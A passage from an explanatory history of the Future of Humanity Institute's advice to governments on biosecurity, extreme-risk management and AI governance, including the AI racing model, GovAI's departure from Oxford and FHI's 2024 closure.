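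Lewis also warned against preparing only for another natural pandemic. He conceded that natural diseases had historically done far more damage than accidents or attacks, and that the record gave no sign of this changing. But he pointed to advances in biotechnology and to accidents that had already happened. The last known cases of smallpox and SARS came from laboratories, as did Britain's foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2007. Lewis believed that engineered or accidental outbreaks would overtake natural ones this century. That prediction is a judgment about how the technology will develop, and past leaks don't prove it.

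On 2 December 2020, Piers Millett of FHI told a House of Lords committee that senior policymakers at a meeting a year earlier had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions (House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2020). He also said that the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence had lost key experts on biological threats.

David Alexander, a professor of disaster reduction at University College London, gave evidence alongside Millett but offered a different explanation. FHI's researchers put much of the blame on having planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. Alexander said that the two overlap by at least 95% for emergency planners, and that the real problem was an "immense gap" between writing plans and being able to carry them out. If he was right, better forecasts would have helped less than protective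 equipment and working contact tracing. The peers gave his view some weight because he was also the committee's specialist adviser, as a member noted in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

### A national institute for biological security

Cassidy Nelson, who co-led FHI's biosecurity group, appeared before the same committee on 3 February 2021. She said the government's 2018 Biological Security Strategy described the risks well. But the strategy had promised that a minister would oversee dual-use research, which could help either medicine or weapons, and she knew of no minister who had taken this on. Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, added that the strategy's governance board had apparently met twice in two years. The ministerial sub-committee above it had disappeared in July 2019 because the government needed the capacity for Brexit, according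 to the transcript (House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2021).

FHI recommended a national institute, which its researchers had described in a working paper. Nelson said the government's planned health protection body would mainly respond to outbreaks, whereas FHI's institute would also assess the full range of biological threats and prepare for them. Its four priorities would be countering biological weapons, developing defences that work against unknown pathogens, promoting responsible biotechnology abroad, and training specialists.

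The Joint Committee had already asked for something very similar. In December 2020 it called for a National Centre for Biosecurity to pool expertise on the whole range of risks, and a task force in the Cabinet Office, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Committee reports on pandemic preparedness*. FHI's evidence may have helped, but others wanted such a body too. Opi Outhwaite, a law lecturer who had also given evidence to the Joint Committee, thought the new public health bodies were not really biosecurity bodies. The government did not accept the proposal for a centre, but it acknowledged the need for a long-term approach and began to review who should be responsible.

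FHI's researchers and their partners later priced the work at £1 million a year, which seems very low. Ord estimated in the same period that a six-person biosecurity unit would cost £514,000, so £1 million would pay for about a dozen officials to cover all four priorities.

### Three lines of defence

Ord wanted to change how the government handled every extreme risk, using a method from banks and other large companies. In those companies, the people who run an activity are responsible for its risks, a separate risk office checks how they manage them, and independent auditors check both. Ord's *Three lines of defence*, which he sent to the Lords committee on 27 January 2021, proposed making eight small units inside government departments responsible for the risks. A senior official would oversee the units, and a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government would do the auditing.

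For example, Alexander told the peers that a solar storm like the one in 1859 narrowly missed the Earth in 2012, and that a hit could have left parts of the world without electricity for years.

| Line | Who | What they would do about a solar storm | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the risk | Two civil servants in the business department or the Cabinet Office | Work out how the electricity grid might fail and what would make it more resilient | £182,000 |
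| Oversees it | A senior official with an office of 11 people | Make a minister responsible, test the plan and assess how vulnerable Britain remains | £999,000 for all risks |
| Audits it | An independent institute with 13 staff | Look for what both have missed and recommend changes | £1.02 million for all risks |

All eight units, the office and the institute would together cost £4.12 million a year, and Ord wanted another £4.14 million to begin making changes. For the grid, the extra money would pay for a study of what needs doing, but not for new transformers or other equipment, which would probably be most of the expense.

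Ministers thought each risk already had an owner. In its reply to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Biosecurity and national security* (2021), the government explained that one department leads on each risk and its Secretary of State is accountable. The Cabinet Office supports the departments' planning and coordinates when a risk affects several of them. Ord answered that nobody outside the department had the power to reject a bad plan. Browne's account of the biosecurity board supports Ord, since a minister was formally responsible for that strategy and very little seems to have happened.

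One part of Ord's plan would have made his third line less independent. He wanted the institute's head to chair a committee to which the overseeing official would report, so that this official would have a superior outside the civil service. But an auditor who also supervises the work becomes partly responsible for it. Ord also told the peers that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that some 20 experts had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. The people proposing the system could therefore have helped to fund and staff it.

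The version of the plan that FHI published later in 2021 gave oversight to a Chief Risk Officer instead of a Deputy National Security Adviser, and its summary no longer mentioned the offer of philanthropic money. It also presented the one-in-six estimate differently. Ord had told the peers that his figures were "rough personal estimates, and other experts will differ". In *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk*, Ord (2021) still called them rough but left out the warning that other experts would differ, and wrote that he had "calculated" the one in six, where earlier he had "estimated" it. The earlier wording was better, because more than half of the total comes from a single rough figure, his 1 in 10 for AI. Without AI, his other figures combine to about 9%.

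### *Future Proof*

FHI gave Britain its fullest advice in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a joint report by eleven authors. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a new think tank led by the former government adviser Angus Mercer, published it on 2 June 2021. Nelson, Lewis and Millett wrote the biosecurity section, and researchers from Cambridge contributed material on AI and risk management. The report uses "extreme risks" to cover both existential and global catastrophic risks, so a minister could accept most of its advice without holding any view about human extinction.

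On biosecurity they repeated the case for a single responsible body, but accepted that the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job. They also wanted:

- a £3 million prize for software that turns raw genetic data from a patient's sample into a result doctors can use, which could identify an unknown virus in the first few patients;
- a Biosecurity Leadership Council, to bring together government, scientists and companies;
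- screening of all orders for synthetic DNA, which FHI had already proposed in 2014.

Their advice on AI was more concrete than anything Cotton-Barratt or Bostrom had told Parliament. They asked for £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, £35 million a year to provide free computing power for safety research and other socially useful work, and a public commitment to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. They also criticised the Ministry of Defence for defining an autonomous weapon as one able to understand "higher-level intent". No system in development was close to meeting that standard, so the definition excluded every weapon that other governments were worried about.

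Ord had also suggested that Britain lead calls for a treaty on risks to humanity's future, an idea he took from the lawyer Guglielmo Verdirame. By February 2022 he was more cautious. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which he wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, proposed starting with "light structures" among like-minded countries as a step towards a treaty.

### What did the government adopt?

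The government was already moving in this direction when *Future Proof* appeared. In his 2020 submission to the *Integrated Review* of security, defence and foreign policy, Bostrom had urged the government to give extreme risks more prominence. The review, published in March 2021, promised a national resilience strategy that would cover "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events, though after a pandemic ministers would probably have done this without his advice. Sandberg reports that the Paymaster General later mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech.

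The Lords committee took up more of Ord's plan. Its final report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government Chief Risk Officer, which is very close to Ord's second line. But the committee was a sympathetic audience. Its members included Martin Rees of the Cambridge centre and Browne, a visiting researcher there, both of whom wrote endorsements for *Future Proof*.

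Ministers accepted only part of the advice. Their Resilience Framework of December 2022 created the post of Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement, which the Joint Committee had also requested. But departments kept lead responsibility for particular risks, and the government did not set up an independent institute to audit them.

Later British policy matched more of FHI's biosecurity advice. The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats together, gave a minister the lead and announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. *Future Proof* had proposed a council with the same name, although Britain already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which the paper suggested as a model. In October 2024 the government also published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but compliance was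 voluntary. *Future Proof* had called for a requirement, with regulation if companies did not all take part.

### Should governments think this way?

The philosopher Émile Torres once supported longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, but became one of its sharpest critics. Ord and Bostrom are closely associated with the view. In "Against Longtermism", an essay published in *Aeon* in October 2021, Torres argued that counting trillions of possible future lives makes present suffering look trivial. On this reasoning, a disaster that kills millions but leaves humanity able to recover would matter little by comparison, and leaders might feel entitled to do terrible things for the sake of the distant future. Torres was especially worried that climate change would be given low priority because it probably won't cause extinction.

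Ord had partly anticipated this in *The Precipice*, where he warned readers never to abandon honesty or ordinary moral limits, however high the stakes seem. In 2023 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley answered more directly about government, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the interests of people alive now, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. They thought longtermists should ask governments for little more than that, because voters have not agreed to large sacrifices for the far future.

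Most of what FHI asked of Britain passes this test. Screening DNA orders and protecting the grid would benefit people alive today, and *Future Proof* mainly compared its costs with the £300 billion that Covid-19 had cost Britain in 2020. Ord's budget gave the AI and climate units almost the same money, £260,000 and £259,000, even though he rated AI a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe.

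Torres's objection has more force against one of Ord's smaller proposals. Ord wanted the Treasury to set "pure time preference" at zero in the discount rate it uses to compare present and future benefits. Officials would then no longer value a benefit less merely because it comes later. Many economists agree with him, but the question is how much the living owe to people who do not yet exist, and Ord presented the change to the Lords among "certain technical changes to Treasury processes".

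## How did FHI's AI governance team form, advise governments and leave Oxford in 2021?

FHI had barely begun to build an AI governance team when Cotton-Barratt and Bostrom spoke to Parliament about AI. The Governance of AI Program started in 2017 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe and became the institute's largest group. It left Oxford in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both the program and the centre were called GovAI.

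### A race with too little caution

Several years before the programme began, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the worry behind it in a simple mathematical model. If developers compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI, each can save time by skimping on safety.

Each team in the model has some ability to build AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. All the teams share a level of enmity, *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

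Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows how able any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is the range of possible abilities, *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) run a 50% risk of disaster and five run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between the two reduces their risk to zero.

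Hostility and extra competitors therefore usually make the race more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. More surprisingly, they found that knowledge of ability also raises the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. For the same two bitter rivals, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own ability. This complicates the case for having countries monitor each other's progress, as arms-control agreements often require, though Armstrong and colleagues conceded that secrecy could also get in the way of trust.

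The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Two of those assumptions are that the first AI will be decisive and that taking care always slows development. A company whose customers pay more for safe products would face different incentives.

### Dafoe's programme

FHI had more money to pursue such questions after 2015, when its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute. A Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre followed in 2016. Sandberg recalls that FHI increasingly realised that solving the technical problem of safety might not be enough, because people would still have to develop and use AI responsibly.

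Dafoe had started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and came to Oxford the next year. FHI needed someone with his background. Open Philanthropy (2017), the foundation that was becoming FHI's main funder, listed the institute's "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy" among its concerns.

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divided the new field into three main parts. The first, the technical landscape, covered what AI systems might be able to do, how soon, and how hard it would be to make them safe. The second, AI politics, covered how governments, companies and the public would behave as they competed for the benefits, and whether that competition could lead to war. The third, ideal governance, covered which values and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. The agenda was mostly a list of questions for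 researchers, so officials would have found little in it to act on.

### What did the team offer policymakers?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, came closer to practical advice. It grew out of a workshop that FHI had organised the year before. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse, and that AI researchers consider misuse when choosing what to work on and warn the people concerned when they could foresee harm. It also recommended borrowing good practice from fields with longer experience of the problem, such as computer security, and bringing a wider range of experts into the discussion.

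Only part of this advice was for governments, and agreeing with all of it would not have committed a minister to changing any policy. Brundage and colleagues put forward more specific ideas for further study. For example, developers might assess the risks of a discovery before publishing it, or let outsiders use a system without releasing its code.

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) corrected many officials' belief that the West had to catch up with China in AI. Many Western observers had drawn that conclusion after China published a national AI plan in 2017. Chinese strategists thought China was behind, because the Obama administration had issued three white papers on AI in 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*. Ding built an index of national AI potential from measures such as hardware, data and research talent. China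 scored about half as much as the United States and led only in access to data, as Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) reported.

A different choice of measures or weights would have changed the ratio, and half the score doesn't mean half the ability. But the United States led on every measure except data, so the finding that China was behind did not depend much on the weights. The finding is also relevant to the racing model, in which the leading team can be more cautious the further ahead it is when everyone's abilities are public. A government that wrongly believes a rival has caught up may therefore take unnecessary risks. Ding also reported that discussion of AI safety was emerging in China, including in a book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent.

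In *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion a year and a company pledges 20% of any annual profit above 1% of that, or $1 trillion. If it made a profit of $100 billion, it would owe nothing. If it made $3 trillion, it would owe 20% of the extra $2 trillion, or $400 billion.

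The promise costs a company almost nothing when it signs, because such profits are so unlikely, and this makes signing easier. Enforcing the promise would be harder, since a company that did earn $3 trillion could afford a long court fight or might try to move the profit to a subsidiary outside the agreement. A government could tax the profit instead, but the revenue would go to that government's country, and O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the benefits to spread across the world.

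### Advice in Brussels and Washington

Dafoe appeared before the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence on 10 October 2018. The programme published by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (2018) listed him on a panel about regulating AI in defence, with Marcel Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. The Parliament had voted a month earlier for an international ban on autonomous weapons. Wendy Anderson, a former Pentagon official on the other panel, said that bans do not work and that a global arms race had already begun.

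Dafoe thought that the EU could help redirect such a race. *AI* (Singh, 2018), an article for *The Parliament Magazine*, quoted him as saying that the EU was in a unique position to be a "counterweight to the US and China" because its members were already trying to balance innovation with social values. Bostrom had told the Lords something similar about Britain a year before, and both men's advice was likely to please their audiences. The hearing did not lead directly to any decision.

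GovAI also answered the European Commission's consultation on its 2020 White Paper on AI. The Commission received more than 1,200 responses before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the effect of any one response would be very hard to identify.

In the United States, Ding testified on 7 June 2019 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The agenda of the commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) lists him as GovAI's China lead and a doctoral student. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he told the commissioners that the United States was ahead in foundational AI and that China had been comparatively successful at adopting business applications. Ding also appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023, after he had left Oxford.

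Dafoe also spoke to the British Parliament, and two GovAI researchers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, helped write the AI section of *Future Proof*. But advising governments was a fairly small part of the team's work before 2021. In a discussion under GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a staff member called most of its work to date "fairly foundational". The staff member added that research with concrete advice had increased only in the past year or two, and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation.

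### Money that FHI could not spend

Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017. FHI was spending about £1 million a year and planned to put £1 million of the grant into its reserves.

In July 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded FHI a much larger grant, worth up to £13.4 million over three years. It committed £6 million at once and made the rest depend on hiring. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists keeping and attracting staff for GovAI among the grant's main purposes. Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* describes the grant as the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

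This condition gave the faculty a great deal of power over the money, because FHI could not hire without the faculty. Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million, or roughly £9 million, by early 2021. But Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and later stopped it.

The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions, and Open Philanthropy still awarded $3.1 million through the university in 2021 for FHI's early-career researchers. But the freeze harmed FHI's work. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), describes how Jan Kulveit wanted to extend FHI's Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but part of it would have paid outside software engineers, and getting the university to accept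 the grant proved too difficult.

The faculty's own reasons are harder to establish. Its chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, recalled that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". University staff complained about people travelling without risk assessments, using Gmail instead of the official email system, and leaving the faculty to pay for a visitor's forgotten SIM card. These complaints were minor, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

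FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and made serious mistakes in how it communicated with the rest of Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar questions in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. The faculty was evidently willing to house such an institute, at least one whose work looked more like ordinary academic philosophy.

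### Why did GovAI leave?

According to Sandberg, GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". GovAI gave a different reason in 2021. DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, and the university told him he could not hold both posts. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment, so it decided to become an independent nonprofit.

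The two accounts fit together fairly well, since the job at DeepMind explains the timing and the bureaucracy helps explain why the staff did not look for a new director. GovAI added that it had already been considering a nonprofit because of the "much lower administrative overhead", and that most of its members worked outside Oxford. GovAI had a reason to be polite, because several people who planned to join the new body still needed the university's permission. Only GovAI's version of its exchange with the university seems to be public.

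The new Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) announced that the Centre for Effective Altruism would be its temporary fiscal sponsor, meaning that the charity would take legal responsibility for GovAI and handle its money. Ben Garfinkel, who had been in Dafoe's original group at Yale, became acting director, and Anderljung became head of policy. Dafoe had expected to be a co-leader but took the advisory role of president, while running DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance.

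GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021. In its annual report, it thanked Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous donor.

Other researchers had moved to AI companies before Dafoe did. Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on policy, and O'Keefe and Leung also went there. Jan Leike, who had worked on technical safety at FHI, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Several junior researchers advised on technology policy in temporary government postings. Leung later joined the British government's AI Safety Institute as chief technology officer and became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in 2025.

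### Did one group of donors pay for the advice?

By 2019 Open Philanthropy was paying for much of the expert advice that governments heard on advanced AI. It was FHI's most important funder and had given $55 million to start CSET. Helen Toner of CSET testified alongside Ding in Washington that June and recommended immigration reform to strengthen American AI. Ding had told Axios the year before that the United States should make sure talented researchers wanted to work and stay there. A commissioner might have thought that two independent experts agreed.

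Open Philanthropy, FHI and GovAI also had people in common. Nick Beckstead, who investigated both of Open Philanthropy's large grants to FHI, had worked there and co-written its 2014 chapter for the Chief Scientific Adviser. The new GovAI had five advisers: Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Dafoe of DeepMind, Ord of FHI, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both sat on OpenAI's board. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a programme led by Remco Zwetsloot, a GovAI affiliate.

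A commenter on GovAI's announcement raised a narrower worry, that a DeepMind employee would help run a group that studied how to regulate DeepMind's parent company. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. It later announced that it did not accept money from private companies. This rule still allowed donations from people who invested in AI companies, and one of GovAI's donors, Tallinn, had led a large investment in Anthropic in 2021.

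These safeguards deal with companies but not with a foundation that supports people who already share its outlook. The best reply to that objection is that FHI's ideas came before the foundation's money. Armstrong and colleagues published their racing model in 2013, when FHI's main funder was the Oxford Martin School and few other donors wanted to support such work. Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about FHI along with its reasons for the first grant. So there is little reason to think it bought FHI's conclusions. But its funding probably affected which views officials heard most often. They should have treated FHI, GovAI and CSET as related sources, even when each had a good argument.

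After GovAI left Oxford, its funding did not become much more varied. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and less than $1 million from two other funders in the same circle.

### FHI's closure and GovAI since

FHI moved to new offices during the pandemic but kept losing staff. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. His colleagues looked for ways to save the institute, including a transfer to the physics faculty, but none succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

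Bostrom told Ough that the university said it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and denied any connection with the email. Its public explanations were vaguer. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In a different statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, reported in *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers. Neither statement mentioned the hiring freeze.

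GovAI has continued as an independent nonprofit and now has closer links with governments than it had at Oxford. The European Commission chose Anderljung as one of the vice-chairs who helped draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. AI companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining companies that do not comply.
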